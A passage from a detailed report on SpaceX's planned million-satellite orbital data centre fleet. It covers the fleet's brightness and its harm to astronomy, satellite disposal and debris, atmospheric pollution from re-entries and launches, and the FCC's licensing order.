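Here $-26.77$ is the Sun's magnitude, $\zeta$ is the satellite's area multiplied by the share of light it reflects, $\phi$ is the angle at the satellite between the Sun and the observer, and $R$ is the distance in metres. The last term is the light lost in the atmosphere, about 0.15 magnitudes for an object overhead. A satellite that has the 800-square-metre area given in SpaceX's May letter and reflects 20 percent of the light would be about magnitude 0, as bright as Vega, when 700 km overhead at sunset.

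The same method matched the average brightness of Starlinks in 2020 and 2021, but it doesn't account for SpaceX's later dimming measures. Newer Starlinks suggest a fainter figure. *The First Observations of Moonlit Satellites* (Caddy, Catsamas and colleagues, 2026) puts a sunlit Starlink V1.5, with a 22 square metre solar array, at roughly magnitude 6. If AI1's 700 square metres of solar arrays reflected light in the same way, it would be about magnitude 3 at 700 km, as bright as many stars in familiar constellations.

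The most detailed model, in *The Impact of Orbital Data Centers on the NSF-DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory* (Jangid, Rawls and colleagues, 2026), gives a fainter result still, typically around magnitude 6, with glints from the solar arrays reaching 2 to 4. It uses measurements of how Starlink's materials reflect light from different angles, and assumes a 400 kW satellite with about 1,700 square metres of solar arrays, more than twice AI1's area. SpaceX may eventually fly satellites close to that size, since Boley and colleagues report that in September the company told the FCC it might use satellites of 1,500 square metres.

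The brightest of the three estimates is about 250 times the faintest, but even the faintest would make the satellites visible to the naked eye in a dark place. Musk's remark is therefore probably wrong for people under dark skies. It may also be wrong for people in cities, depending on design details that SpaceX has not published.

### Why they would stay visible for longer

A satellite is visible at night only while it is in sunlight and the observer is in darkness. The higher it flies, the further the Sun has to sink before the Earth's shadow reaches it. A satellite overhead at altitude $h$ enters the shadow when the Sun is at an angle $d$ below the horizon, where

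$$\cos d = \frac{R_E}{R_E + h}$$

and $R_E$ is the Earth's radius. Satellites low in the sky on the Sun's side remain lit until the Sun is about twice as far down. The table gives the times after sunset at the equator around an equinox, when the Sun sinks by 15 degrees an hour.

| Altitude | Satellites overhead go dark | Last satellites near the horizon go dark |
|---|---|---|
| 550 km | 1 hour 30 minutes | 3 hours |
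| 700 km | 1 hour 45 minutes | 3 hours 25 minutes |
| 1,000 km | 2 hours | 4 hours |

The same happens in reverse before dawn. At higher latitudes in summer, the Sun stays closer to the horizon, so satellites remain lit for more of the night. The IAU recommends flying below 600 km partly for this reason, but four of the six groups in SpaceX's May layout are higher.

At middle latitudes, Starmind's dawn-dusk satellites would be high in the sky around 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., and in the evening they would sink out of view over the next few hours. The worst effects would come in winter, because in summer it is still light at 6 p.m. John Barentine expects satellites in these orbits to be visible "probably all night long," which fits high latitudes better. Boley and colleagues find that beyond about 60 degrees north or south, part of the ring of satellites would be above the horizon throughout the winter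 night. Those latitudes include communities in northern Canada and research stations in Antarctica.

### How many people would see

Boley and colleagues simulated the sky with every group in SpaceX's May layout filled to its maximum, for a total of about 1.2 million satellites of 800 square metres each. They wrote two separate programs to check their results. The table gives their counts for 6 p.m. at the winter solstice, at a latitude of 30 degrees, about that of Cairo or New Orleans. The Sun is then about 11 degrees below the horizon and the sky is nearly dark.

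| Brighter than magnitude | Starmind satellites above the horizon | Stars above the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,100 | 1 at most |
| 3 | 66,000 | 56 |
| 4 | 85,000 | 180 |
| 5 | 98,000 | 500 |
| 6 | 110,000 | 1,700 |
| 7 | 110,000 | 4,000 |

Trees and buildings often hide the lowest part of the sky, but 79,000 satellites brighter than magnitude 5 would still be more than 10 degrees above the horizon, compared with 470 stars that bright. With a fleet of one million, the satellite figures would be about a sixth lower.

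This is close to the worst time of day and year at that latitude, but in the simulation, tens of thousands of satellites brighter than magnitude 5 are visible at sunset from almost everywhere in every season. At midnight, that many are visible only from the polar regions. At 50 degrees north or south, the satellites in 30-degree orbits would never rise much more than 10 degrees above the horizon, so people there would mostly see the dawn-dusk rings.

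The rings' appearance would depend on how precisely SpaceX aligned them. If all the dawn-dusk planes faced the same two directions, the satellites would form bright arcs across the sky, possibly more prominent than the Milky Way. If the planes varied by up to 10 degrees either way, the satellites would cover much of the sky. Astronomers could sometimes point their telescopes away from narrow arcs, but they would have few clear areas if the satellites were spread widely.

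The totals depend heavily on the satellites' brightness. If SpaceX made every satellite 100 times dimmer than Boley and colleagues assume, only the 5,100 they expect to be brighter than magnitude 0 would be brighter than magnitude 5. Those satellites would still outnumber the stars of that brightness by about ten to one.

Hainaut (2026), in *Large or bright satellite constellations*, gets a much lower count because he assumes fainter satellites and spreads the dawn-dusk ones more evenly around the globe. He finds that if each of a million satellites were magnitude 5 when seen from 550 km away, nearly 2,000 would be brighter than magnitude 7 over Chile about an hour after sunset, around half the number of stars a person could see there. If they were magnitude 7 at that distance, almost none would be visible to the naked eye.

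Some public warnings have been less careful. In Information Age's *How Elon Musk's 1 million AI satellites would impact the sky* (2026), the astronomer Michael Brown writes that the satellites will be "brighter than any star" in the early evening and that hundreds will be above the horizon wherever people are. But even in the bright simulation by Boley and colleagues, only about 5 percent of the satellites above the horizon are brighter than magnitude 0, which is fainter than Sirius, the brightest star. "Hundreds" is also far too low, since an average place on Earth would have about 55,000 of a million Starmind satellites above its horizon, though many would be in the Earth's shadow at night.

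In these simulations, every satellite is also in its final orbit and under control. If satellites last five years and take two months to climb and another two to descend, as Boley and colleagues assume, about 7 percent would be outside their working orbits at any time. In a fleet of a million, that is around 70,000 satellites, and their brightness could be quite different from that of the rest. Failed satellites could tumble and flash as their solar arrays caught the Sun.

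### The Rubin Observatory

Satellites would be a particular problem for the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile. It has an 8.4 m mirror and a camera that covers a circle of sky 3.5 degrees across, seven times the width of the full Moon, and it is beginning a ten-year survey of the southern sky.

Jangid and colleagues simulated a year of that survey with 998,240 satellites in SpaceX's March layout. They calculated which satellites would cross each 30-second exposure, whether they would be in sunlight, how bright they would be and how many pixels they would spoil. On average, about 20 percent of exposures contained a streak from at least one sunlit satellite, but on the worst nights more than 80 percent did. About 84 percent of the streaks were brighter than magnitude 7.

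The damage would be concentrated in twilight, when the survey makes a quarter of its observations. A typical twilight exposure would contain about 100 streaks. Twilight exposures would lose about 7 percent of their pixels on average, and the worst would lose 96 percent. The survey could continue, because about 82 percent of all exposures would lose nothing. But twilight is when astronomers look for asteroids close to the Sun's direction, including some that could hit the Earth. The observatory typically needs six separate observations to confirm a new object in the solar system, so losing one can mean missing the object.

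Shrinking the fleet would reduce image losses less than proportionally. With a tenth of the satellites, the average twilight loss fell only to 2.3 percent, because a single very bright streak can ruin much of an image.

One magnitude can matter so much because a bright enough streak disturbs the electronics of Rubin's camera and creates false "ghost" streaks beside the real one. Hainaut counts these ghosts, while Jangid and colleagues count the streaks themselves and, for the very brightest, the whole detector chips they cross. Hainaut finds that, about an hour and a half after sunset, a million satellites of magnitude 7 would spoil 1 to 3 percent of a Rubin image. At magnitude 6, they would spoil 39 percent of an image taken overhead, and lower in the sky they would spoil the average pixel more than once. SpaceX would therefore have to meet the brightness limit very reliably.

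### Other telescopes on the ground

For most large telescopes, the number of satellites matters more. Hainaut modelled a camera on the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope in Chile that photographs a patch of sky a fifth as wide as the full Moon. With a million satellites at magnitude 7, a five-minute exposure taken well after dark would contain about 4 trails if the camera pointed overhead and 12 if it pointed lower in the sky. The trails would spoil 6 to 16 percent of the image.

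The telescope now loses less than 3 percent of its data to equipment faults and about 10 percent to bad weather, so satellites could become its largest source of losses. Losses to satellites would drop below 1 percent only when the Sun was more than 60 degrees below the horizon, which it is for about four hours on a winter night, two hours on a spring or autumn night, and never in summer.

The roughly 60,000 communications satellites already planned would spoil well under 1 percent of the same images. Hainaut concludes that orbit should hold fewer than about 100,000 satellites, even if all of them meet the brightness limit. Starmind alone would have ten times that many. This is a serious problem for SpaceX's position, because satellites invisible to the eye would still harm astronomy.

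Satellites could also brighten the whole sky, hiding faint objects even where there are no trails. Hainaut finds that light scattered in the air from a million magnitude 7 satellites would brighten the sky by only 0.1 to 0.2 percent. For instruments that cannot pick out individual trails, the satellites would add a further 0.6 to 1.5 percent. Jangid and colleagues find increases of more than 1,000 percent near twilight on moonless nights. They assumed brighter satellites and considered times closer to sunset, but the two estimates are too far apart to treat either as settled.

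Moonlight could make satellites detectable even in the Earth's shadow. Caddy and colleagues photographed the International Space Station lit only by the Moon and by moonlight reflected from the Earth. Its median magnitude was 12, far too faint for the naked eye but easy for their 0.6 m telescope to detect. Their model suggests that telescopes of that size could detect large planned satellites at midnight on up to about 11 nights a month.

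### Telescopes in orbit

Satellites can pass above telescopes in low orbit, as they do above ground telescopes, but much closer. The Hubble Space Telescope flies at roughly 500 km, below all of Starmind's planned shells. A satellite passing 100 km from Hubble would look about 50 times as bright as it would from 700 km below.

Boley and colleagues warn that dimming the satellites as seen from Earth, as SpaceX does to protect observers on the ground, could make things worse for telescopes in space. A mirror-like surface, for example, reflects sunlight away from the ground, and some of that light could reach a telescope in orbit.

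### Heat and radio noise

AI1's chips would turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, up to 150 kW per satellite, which the radiators would have to send into space as infrared light. Darker paint would not hide this glow, which would continue in the Earth's shadow. In its March reply to SpaceX, the American Astronomical Society called it "physically impossible" to make hot satellites faint at these wavelengths. It said SpaceX had offered only to "establish appropriate infrared guidelines".

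Radio telescopes work day and night, so darkness does not protect them from the noise of satellites' electronics. *A reversed solar illumination dependence of unintended emission from Starlink Direct-to-Cell satellites* (2026) analyses 112,377 detections of such noise from 1,798 Starlinks at 72 to 234 MHz, far below the frequencies Starlink uses for internet service. Satellites that connect directly to phones tended to be noisier than the others. Starmind would carry much more computing equipment, but nobody has measured how much noise AI1 makes.

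SpaceX says its radio links would add little interference because it would use them only as a backup. The American Astronomical Society replied that this is impossible to check without knowing how many satellites would transmit at once, how often and for how long.

### What astronomers want

The American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to reject the application. It argued that magnitude 7 is a target for a modest number of satellites and "should not be misconstrued" as a level at which hundreds of thousands would do no harm. Hainaut's results support this argument. The society also wanted SpaceX to study the harm to telescopes funded by US taxpayers, or pay for such a study, before launching the fleet.

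After the FCC approved the plan in November, the society said it was "disheartened and dismayed", according to Planetizen's *Musk to launch 1 million data centers into space* (2026). The society said the constellation would undermine both decades of federal investment in observatories and the public's ability to enjoy the night sky.

Astronomy's *New satellite constellations could ruin the night sky, astronomers warn* reports that the Royal Astronomical Society, the European Southern Observatory and the IAU also sent the FCC objections to the plan. Robert Massey, the society's deputy executive director, said the plan and a separate proposal for mirrors in orbit would have a "disastrous impact" on astronomy.

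### SpaceX's reply and its record

SpaceX takes the issue more seriously in its filings than Musk did in the video. In its March reply to objectors, SpaceX called brightness "a core design criterion" and set magnitude 7 as its goal. It said it had begun working with NASA, the National Science Foundation and the Rubin Observatory on ways to predict and avoid interference from its lasers. It also plans to deploy the fleet in phases, which the American Astronomical Society took as an admission that the threat is real. A gradual launch would also give astronomers time to measure the first satellites.

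To make its Starlink satellites look dimmer from the ground, SpaceX has changed the angle of the satellites and their solar panels, and covered the sides that face the Earth with a mirror-like film that reflects sunlight away from the ground. Hainaut reports that an improved version of the film scatters about 100 times less light than an earlier one. SpaceX also offers its dimming products to other operators, according to a presentation it gave to radio astronomers.

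Even so, most Starlinks are still brighter than magnitude 7, according to the American Astronomical Society, which cites published measurements. The society says SpaceX wrongly claimed in March to have met that limit. Dimming measures can also become less effective over time. *Secular Brightness Trends of Starlink and OneWeb Satellites* (Mallama, 2026) found that Starlinks with sunshades, known as VisorSats, brightened by 0.6 magnitudes, or about 70 percent, between 2021 and 2026. Satellites of the rival OneWeb constellation dimmed by 0.4 magnitudes over the years Mallama studied.

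AI1 would be harder to dim than a Starlink because solar arrays make up seven-eighths of its area and have to face the Sun to power the chips. Turning the arrays away by 20 degrees would reduce their power by about 6 percent, and turning them by 45 degrees would reduce it by 29 percent. SpaceX would have to make AI1 several hundred times fainter to meet the IAU's limits, according to the matt-sphere estimate. Jangid and colleagues estimate that a typical satellite would need to be only about three to five times fainter, though its glints would need far more dimming.

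SpaceX could also turn its satellites to keep glints away from a particular observatory. Jangid and colleagues think this could prevent many of the worst streaks at Rubin, but might send the light towards another telescope. Observatories could point east after sunset and west before dawn, away from most of the sunlit satellites. Timing exposures to avoid individual satellites works for at most a few thousand bright ones.

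## Replacing and disposing of the satellites

Satellites wear out, so SpaceX would have to keep replacing them for as long as it ran Starmind, however much room there is in orbit.

### How many satellites would retire

If a fleet stays at full size, the number of satellites that retire each year equals the fleet's size divided by a satellite's lifetime. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts the design life of satellites in low Earth orbit at about five years. At that rate, 200,000 satellites in a fleet of a million would retire each year, or about 550 a day.

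SpaceX burned up about 1.4 Starlink satellites a day in the six months to May 2026, so Starmind's rate would be nearly 400 times as high. Over the same period, SpaceX decommissioned another 349 satellites that it had not yet brought down, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX vaporizes 260 Starlink satellites in six months using Earth's atmosphere*.

SpaceX gives no lifetime for Starmind satellites in its technical attachment, so the table covers several. Its figures are based on the 3,000 kg satellite in SpaceX's May letter and 100 tonnes of cargo per Starship flight. The shortest lifetime might apply if newer chips made the old ones uneconomic before they broke.

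| Lifetime | Retirements a year | Retirements a day | Mass to replace each year | Starship flights a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 333,000 | 913 | 1,000,000 tonnes | 10,000 |
| 5 years | 200,000 | 548 | 600,000 tonnes | 6,000 |
| 8 years | 125,000 | 342 | 375,000 tonnes | 3,750 |
| 10 years | 100,000 | 274 | 300,000 tonnes | 3,000 |

If SpaceX launched 200,000 satellites a year and each lasted five years, the fleet would reach a million after five years. Every later launch would only replace worn-out satellites, and over 20 years at full size, SpaceX would have to dispose of four million of them.

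### Three ways to dispose of a satellite

SpaceX told the FCC that it would burn some satellites up in the atmosphere, park others in orbits above 2,000 km and send others into orbit around the Sun. Each satellite would keep enough propellant to go down or up and avoid collisions on the way.

The next table gives estimates of what each route requires, assuming thrusters like Starlink's, which expel gas at about 25 km per second and push gently for weeks or months.

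| Route | Speed change from 715 km | Speed change from 975 km | Propellant for a 3,000 kg satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down to 300 km, where drag soon finishes the job | 0.23 km per second | 0.36 km per second | 30 to 45 kg |
| Up to 2,100 km | 0.64 km per second | 0.51 km per second | 60 to 80 kg |
| Into orbit around the Sun | about 7 km per second | about 7 km per second | about 750 kg |

Letting satellites burn up in the atmosphere takes the least propellant and removes them for good. But if each descent took two months, as Boley and colleagues assume, about 33,000 satellites would be descending at any time. They would pass through the altitudes of the International Space Station and China's space station. SpaceX says it coordinates such crossings with both countries' space agencies.

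SpaceX says that sending satellites up instead would avoid a second trip through the most crowded part of low Earth orbit and keep their metal out of the atmosphere. It also suggests that someone could later recycle the parked satellites.

Parking has the drawback that dead satellites accumulate. SpaceX says that they would take more than 200 years to sink back to 2,000 km, and that each would have less than a 1 in 100 chance of a collision over 100 years. Even if SpaceX met that limit, the 200,000 satellites it parked in a single year could have up to 2,000 collisions over the following century, or half as many if they hit only one another.

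Meeting the limit would also be difficult. If satellites of AI1's size were on random orbits between 2,000 and 2,500 km, each one's risk would exceed 1 in 100 over a century once there were more than about 160 of them, by the formula for chance collisions. Counting only hits between their bodies and radiators raises the number to about 400. SpaceX could operate more by spreading them over a much greater range of altitudes or by arranging their orbits carefully. It says it is working on "strategically" placing them, but it has not chosen the altitudes.

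Orbits around the Sun have far more room, so Musk's argument is strongest there. But at 750 kg of propellant per satellite, sending 200,000 satellites a year there would take 150,000 tonnes, all of which Starship would first have to lift into orbit. That may suit a small share of the fleet, but it is an expensive way to dispose of all of it.

The FCC normally requires satellites in low Earth orbit to re-enter within five years of the end of their missions. It has deferred a decision on SpaceX's alternatives.

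### When a satellite fails first

All three routes need a working satellite. FCC rules set a minimum 90 percent chance of successful disposal, with a goal of 99 percent for large constellations, and SpaceX says it has demonstrated more than 99 percent. If a fleet retired 200,000 satellites a year, a 99 percent success rate would leave 2,000 failures, and Starlink's recent failure rate would leave about a third as many.

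Drag would take decades to bring down a dead satellite from Starmind's highest band. A satellite that failed while climbing to a disposal orbit could be stranded even higher, between 1,000 and 2,000 km, for centuries. The risk is lower for satellites heading down, because they reach thicker air each day.

SpaceX plans to test satellites at low altitudes first, so that drag can remove any that fail because of a design fault. In its March reply to objectors, SpaceX added that it was developing designs to reduce the collision risk from dead satellites. The Secure World Foundation asked the FCC to require a disposal analysis for the whole system, which would cover the expected number of failures across the fleet as well as each satellite's chance of failure.

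### Pieces that reach the ground

*Space Sustainability* (2026) explains that NASA requires a re-entering object to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring or killing someone. SpaceX offers either to meet the same limit for each satellite or to ensure that no surviving piece lands with more than 15 joules of energy, about that of a 1 kg weight dropped from 1.5 m.

The limit of 1 in 10,000 is reasonable for a single spacecraft. But if 200,000 satellites a year each carried that risk, they would be expected to injure or kill 20 people a year. To reduce this to one person a decade, the risk from each satellite would have to be 1 in 2 million. SpaceX would therefore need to build satellites that burn up almost completely, an approach called design for demise.

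It is hard to guarantee that a satellite will burn up completely, especially one as heavy as AI1. In 2025 SpaceX acknowledged that a 2.5 kg piece of aluminium found on a Canadian farm had come from a Starlink satellite it had designed to burn up.

Aiming re-entries at the open ocean would reduce the danger. SpaceX says it will attempt this, but its fallback is an uncontrolled re-entry, which is the only option for a dead satellite. On 19 February 2025, the upper stage of a SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket broke up over central Europe after the company had lost control of it. The Polish Space Agency had predicted that the stage might pass over Poland, and several tanks landed near the city of Poznań without hurting anyone. *Optical and Radar Observations of the February 2025 Falcon 9 Upper-Stage Re-entry* (2026) reconstructs the paths of the fragments from camera and radar records.

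### Metal in the upper atmosphere

Design for demise protects people on the ground by making more of the satellite burn up in the atmosphere. As the satellite burns, its aluminium forms particles of aluminium oxide, from nanometres to micrometres across. These slowly sink into the stratosphere, which contains the ozone layer.

Chlorine from banned refrigerants is still present in the stratosphere, much of it in harmless compounds. Reactions on the surface of aluminium oxide particles can turn this chlorine into forms that destroy ozone. The particles also absorb and scatter radiation, which can change temperatures and winds.

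Rain and wind clear pollution near the ground within weeks. At high altitude, only much slower processes remove it, the atmospheric chemist Eloise Marais of University College London told Space.com. 凤凰网's *SpaceX想把100万颗AI卫星送上太空 这对地球气候意味着什么？* (2026), a Chinese version of the article, includes her comments. Aaron Boley, one of the astronomers who simulated Starmind's effect on the night sky, said in the same article that launches and re-entries affect the upper atmosphere far more than people would expect.

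In 2023, a team led by Daniel Murphy of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported finding aluminium and other metals from spacecraft in about 10 percent of the larger sulphuric acid particles in the stratosphere. The Falcon 9 that broke up in February 2025 gave researchers a chance to trace pollution to a single re-entry, according to Inside Climate News' *What Goes Up Must Come Down*. About 20 hours later, a laser instrument in Germany detected roughly ten times the usual amount of lithium at an altitude of about 96 km.

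Nobody has yet measured any ozone loss from re-entering satellites, so estimates of the harm come from models. In 2025 Christopher Maloney and colleagues simulated 10,000 tonnes of aluminium oxide entering the atmosphere each year. In the simulation, parts of the upper atmosphere warmed by up to about 1.5°C, and the winds that circle Antarctica in winter weakened. These changes in temperature and wind made the ozone hole that forms there each spring less severe, but chemical reactions on the particles could make it worse.

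Starmind could produce far more than 10,000 tonnes. If its satellites last five years and none are parked in higher orbits, 600,000 tonnes of them would burn up each year. Meteoroids bring roughly 10,000 tonnes of material into the atmosphere each year, though estimates vary widely, and little of it is aluminium.

If aluminium made up a third of the satellites' mass and all of it became fine oxide particles, the satellites would produce about 380,000 tonnes of these particles a year, 38 times the amount Maloney and colleagues simulated. If only a tenth of the aluminium became fine particles, the amount would still be nearly four times what they simulated. SpaceX has not said how much aluminium AI1 contains. The effects might not grow in proportion to the pollution, so multiplying the simulated warming by four or 38 would not give a reliable estimate.

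*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* makes the gap look larger by comparing the same 10,000 tonnes with Musk's goal of launching 1 to 10 million tonnes a year. But the 10,000 tonnes is oxide in the atmosphere, while Musk's figure is cargo going into orbit, only some of which would burn up as aluminium.

Marais and her colleague Connor Barker did the most direct study of the plan. Tangermann (2026), in *Putting One Million SpaceX Data Centers in Space*, reports that they found re-entries could release up to 150 times the 2025 amount of nitrogen oxides. The heat of re-entry forms these gases from the air, and they can also destroy ozone. A heat shield doesn't prevent this, so a reusable Starship would produce them every time it returned from orbit, though it would leave far less metal behind than a rocket stage that burned up.

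Marais and Barker had to make large assumptions because SpaceX has not published some of the basic data, and it is unclear how much nitrogen oxide Starship's booster produces when it returns. They also estimated only emissions, and 150 times the emissions may not cause 150 times the damage. Tangermann's headline calls the plan an "environmental catastrophe", but an estimate of emissions is not enough to establish that.

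### Emissions from the launches

Marais and Barker estimate that SpaceX would need at least 5,000 Starship flights a year, or about 14 a day. Their estimate is close to the table's figure of 6,000 a year for satellites that last five years. There were about 330 orbital launches worldwide in 2025. The Center for Space Environmentalism told the FCC that the fleet would need "nearly daily" launches, and therefore understated the traffic. Musk's goal of launching a million tonnes a year would take about 10,000 flights a year.

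The number of launches would be about 15 times today's, but Marais and Barker expect total launch emissions to rise more than 150-fold. The difference is plausible because Starship burns about ten times as much propellant as a Falcon 9.

Soot, which absorbs sunlight and can stay in the upper atmosphere for up to three years, might increase less. Starship's methane burns more cleanly than the kerosene in a Falcon 9, but Marais expects Starship's greater size to cancel most of the benefit, so each launch would produce about as much soot as existing rockets do. Soot from launches would then grow roughly in line with the number of launches, about 15-fold.

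These estimates rest on limited evidence. The Space Review reports that there is still little data on how launches and re-entries affect atmospheric chemistry and climate, and that the German Aerospace Center is working on models of launch emissions.

### SpaceX's answer

In March, SpaceX told the FCC that critics "reasonably ask" about effects on the atmosphere. It promised to study these effects with NASA, the National Science Foundation and other agencies, and to time some re-entries so that scientists could observe them. It also said it would launch the satellites in phases, so that it could compare the models with measurements and make changes before expanding.

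SpaceX also argues that orbital data centers would do less environmental harm than those on the ground. It has a good case on carbon dioxide. Supplying 120 GW from gas-fired power stations would emit roughly 400 million tonnes a year. Six thousand Starship flights, each burning about 1,100 tonnes of methane, would emit about 18 million. Making the fuel and the satellites would add to that, and the advantage would shrink if the data centers on the ground ran on solar or nuclear power. But lower carbon emissions would not protect the ozone layer from metal particles or nitrogen oxides.

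The Space Review's *Space launch and reentry environmental concerns are real, but can be mitigated* also argues that newer rockets such as Starship may have a lower environmental impact even if they fly more often. SpaceX says that reuse reduces carbon emissions per tonne launched and leaves no upper stages to burn up. But the satellites would still burn up, and they account for most of the metal.

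Starting small is a sensible response to this much uncertainty, but it works only if SpaceX waits for the results. The first satellites would probably not retire for several years, and their particles could take years more to reach the ozone layer. If SpaceX expanded as fast as Musk hopes, hundreds of thousands of satellites could be in orbit before anyone had measured how the first few thousand affected the atmosphere.

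## What the US regulator decided

The FCC regulates radio, but it also judges the safety of orbits because American satellites need its permission to transmit, and the Communications Act of 1934 lets it grant a licence only when doing so serves the public interest. In 2004 the agency concluded that the public interest includes limiting space debris and began asking satellite applicants for a debris plan. In 2022 it gave operators in low Earth orbit five years, instead of 25, to remove a satellite after its mission ends.

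Other US agencies have narrower roles. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches and re-entries, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration licenses satellites that photograph the Earth. No agency has a general power to license what a satellite does in orbit. Mondaq's legal analysis *Bringing Order to Orbit* says orbital data centers raise questions about how far the FCC's authority extends beyond radio. An executive order has directed the Department of Commerce to evaluate ways to regulate such new activities.

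Starmind would rely on radio less than most satellites do. SpaceX would send nearly all its data by laser, which international radio rules don't cover because they stop at 3,000 GHz, far below the frequency of laser light. The FCC's authority over a million satellites therefore depends on a radio link that SpaceX wants only as a backup.

### What the FCC can require

The FCC can attach conditions to a licence, as it did for the second generation of Starlink satellites. SpaceX asked for nearly 30,000, and in December 2022 the FCC approved 7,500. SpaceX has to add up the years that its failed satellites will remain in orbit and stop launching if the total passes 100. Two failures would exceed such a limit in Starmind's highest band, where a dead satellite would take roughly 75 years to come down.

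In January 2026 the FCC approved another 7,500 second-generation Starlink satellites and deferred its decision on the rest. SpaceX then had permission for half of the satellites it had requested more than five years earlier. By comparison, it got permission for up to a million Starmind satellites ten months after applying.

The FCC can also fine an operator or revoke its licence, but its penalties over debris have been small. In 2023 Dish Network paid $150,000, the first such penalty, for leaving an old television satellite in a lower disposal orbit than it had promised. The agency's legal authority over debris is also uncertain. Congress has never explicitly granted it, and in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. An operator could ask a court to strike down a strict debris condition.

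### From the application to the order

The FCC (2026) accepted SpaceX's application on 4 February, five days after the company filed it. Opponents had until 6 March to object, SpaceX had until 16 March to respond, and the opponents had a final week to reply.

Two rival satellite operators, Amazon and Viasat, objected. According to *About those one million satellites* (Rising, 2026), Amazon argued that the application lacked basic information about orbits and radio use and included no deployment plan or satellite design. Viasat argued that a million satellites transmitting at once could drown out other operators' signals.

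Both companies compete with SpaceX and would benefit from a delay, but Amazon's complaint about missing information was reasonable. SpaceX did not settle on its six groups of orbits until 29 May, more than two months after the formal comment period closed. Amazon also has satellites to protect. Its Leo constellation flies at about 590 to 630 km, between Starmind's lowest and middle bands, so many Starmind satellites would cross those altitudes on their way up and down.

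The Secure World Foundation called the wave of data center applications "a qualitative shift in the scale" of constellations. It asked the FCC for a "robust technical review" covering launches, re-entries and astronomy as well as radio, but did not ask it to refuse permission. Foreign and international bodies could also comment, and several astronomical organisations objected.

Rising does not list NASA among the objectors. NASA had been more outspoken about second-generation Starlink. In February 2022 it warned the FCC that 30,000 more satellites would increase the number of tracked objects below 600 km more than fivefold. It was worried about its own spacecraft and about finding clear moments to launch.

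While the application was pending, the FCC (2026) also rewrote its licensing rules. On 22 July all three commissioners approved a reform that sets "bright-line criteria" for deciding whether an application serves the public interest and removes many older requirements. It also requires satellite operators to share tracking data. This responds to SpaceX's complaint about operators that don't share their flight paths, but a US rule cannot bind Chinese or Russian operators without a US licence.

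The order, DA 26-1273, came on 25 November, after the September exchange between SpaceX and the Center for Space Environmentalism. "DA" stands for delegated authority, meaning that FCC staff issued the decision without a vote by the commissioners. Chairman Brendan Carr announced it.

### What SpaceX may launch

The order allows up to one million satellites in six groups of orbits. As Rising describes them, the orbits' altitudes match the layout SpaceX proposed in May. The highest permitted altitude is 1,002 km, about half the 2,000 km SpaceX requested in January.

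The permission covers up to a million satellites, and Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* points out that it does not specify whether SpaceX has to launch all of them. SpaceX would need further approval to launch more than a million. It may want to do so, as Rising notes that the prospectus for its stock market listing mentions "potentially millions of satellites".

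The FCC set strict conditions on SpaceX's radio use. According to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*, SpaceX may transmit to the ground at 18.8 to 19.3 GHz and receive at 28.6 to 29.1 GHz, but only for backup or emergency tracking and command of its satellites. It must coordinate with current and future operators that use these frequencies and accept any interference from them. If its signals cause documented harm, it must immediately stop the transmissions responsible and fix the problem. These conditions largely meet Viasat's objection.

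The licence lasts 15 years from the day SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works. If that happened at the end of 2027, the licence would expire at the end of 2042, two years after the deadline for completing the fleet, and SpaceX would have to seek a renewal. SpaceX also has to report to the FCC by 1 January and 1 July each year. According to Newsweek, the reports include how many satellites SpaceX has deployed, how many communicated with the Earth during the reporting period and how many it has taken out of service.

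### The deadlines

SpaceX asked the FCC to waive its launch deadlines, but the FCC greatly extended them instead. *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* gives the dates. The last column of the table shows the slowest launch rate that would meet the new deadlines.

| Deadline | Satellites required | Average launched per day since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 | |
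| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 | 137 |
| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 | 365 |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 684 |

These rates don't include replacements. If satellites last five years, those launched between the first two deadlines would wear out before the last deadline, and the final rate would rise to about 820 a day.

The schedule is still far slower than Musk's own, since he hopes to be launching hundreds of thousands of satellites a year by about 2030. It also gives SpaceX time for the gradual start it promised the FCC, because the company could fly a few thousand satellites for several years and study the results. But after 2035 the deadlines give SpaceX a reason to fill orbit quickly, because it could lose part of its licence if it paused to investigate a debris or ozone problem.

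It is unclear how much SpaceX could lose by missing a deadline. Rising writes that missing any deadline makes the grant "null and void". Under the FCC's long-standing rule, which is milder, an operator that misses a deadline after launching some satellites keeps those but loses the right to add more. If SpaceX had 300,000 satellites in orbit in November 2038, it would have to stop at that number under the milder rule, but would lose the right to operate any of them under the harsher one. The FCC would be reluctant to enforce the harsher rule, because a fleet that size would endanger everyone else if SpaceX could not legally send it commands.

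### Collisions, debris and disposal

The FCC withheld part of its approval over debris. GeekRadar reported that the four groups of orbits above 600 km still need a debris plan. The two lower groups can hold about 200,000 satellites, enough to meet the 2035 deadline but not the 2038 one. To stay on schedule, SpaceX will need the FCC to accept a plan for the higher orbits within 12 years. That gives the agency a chance to see how the first satellites behave before it rules on the riskier altitudes, provided it is willing to reject SpaceX's plan.

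CircleID reports that the FCC also deferred SpaceX's request for alternatives to re-entry. For now, the company has to plan on burning up all its old satellites, which protects orbit but harms the atmosphere.

The FCC's decision does not rely on Musk's argument about the size of space. The FCC treated satellites at 975 km differently from those at 575 km, which it would have had no reason to do if there were so much room that crowding could not happen. The closest thing to his argument in the proceeding was SpaceX's March calculation of how little of the volume its satellites would use.

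Carr made a different case for approval, based on the benefits of orbital computing. In a statement quoted by Newsweek, he said, "America is leading the world into the era of super intelligence," and called the decision "a bold new frontier" for the computing that US growth needs. On X he wrote that Starmind and its competitors would use solar power to extend the American lead. His argument does not settle whether a million satellites can fly safely.

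A better defence of the order is that it commits nobody to a million satellites. SpaceX has to prove that the technology works, finance it and satisfy the FCC about debris before most of the fleet can fly. Refusing outright would have prevented even a small trial that could settle some of the scientific disputes. But the FCC could have allowed a trial without authorising the whole fleet, as it had with Starlink, approving 7,500 satellites at a time.

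### Astronomy and the atmosphere

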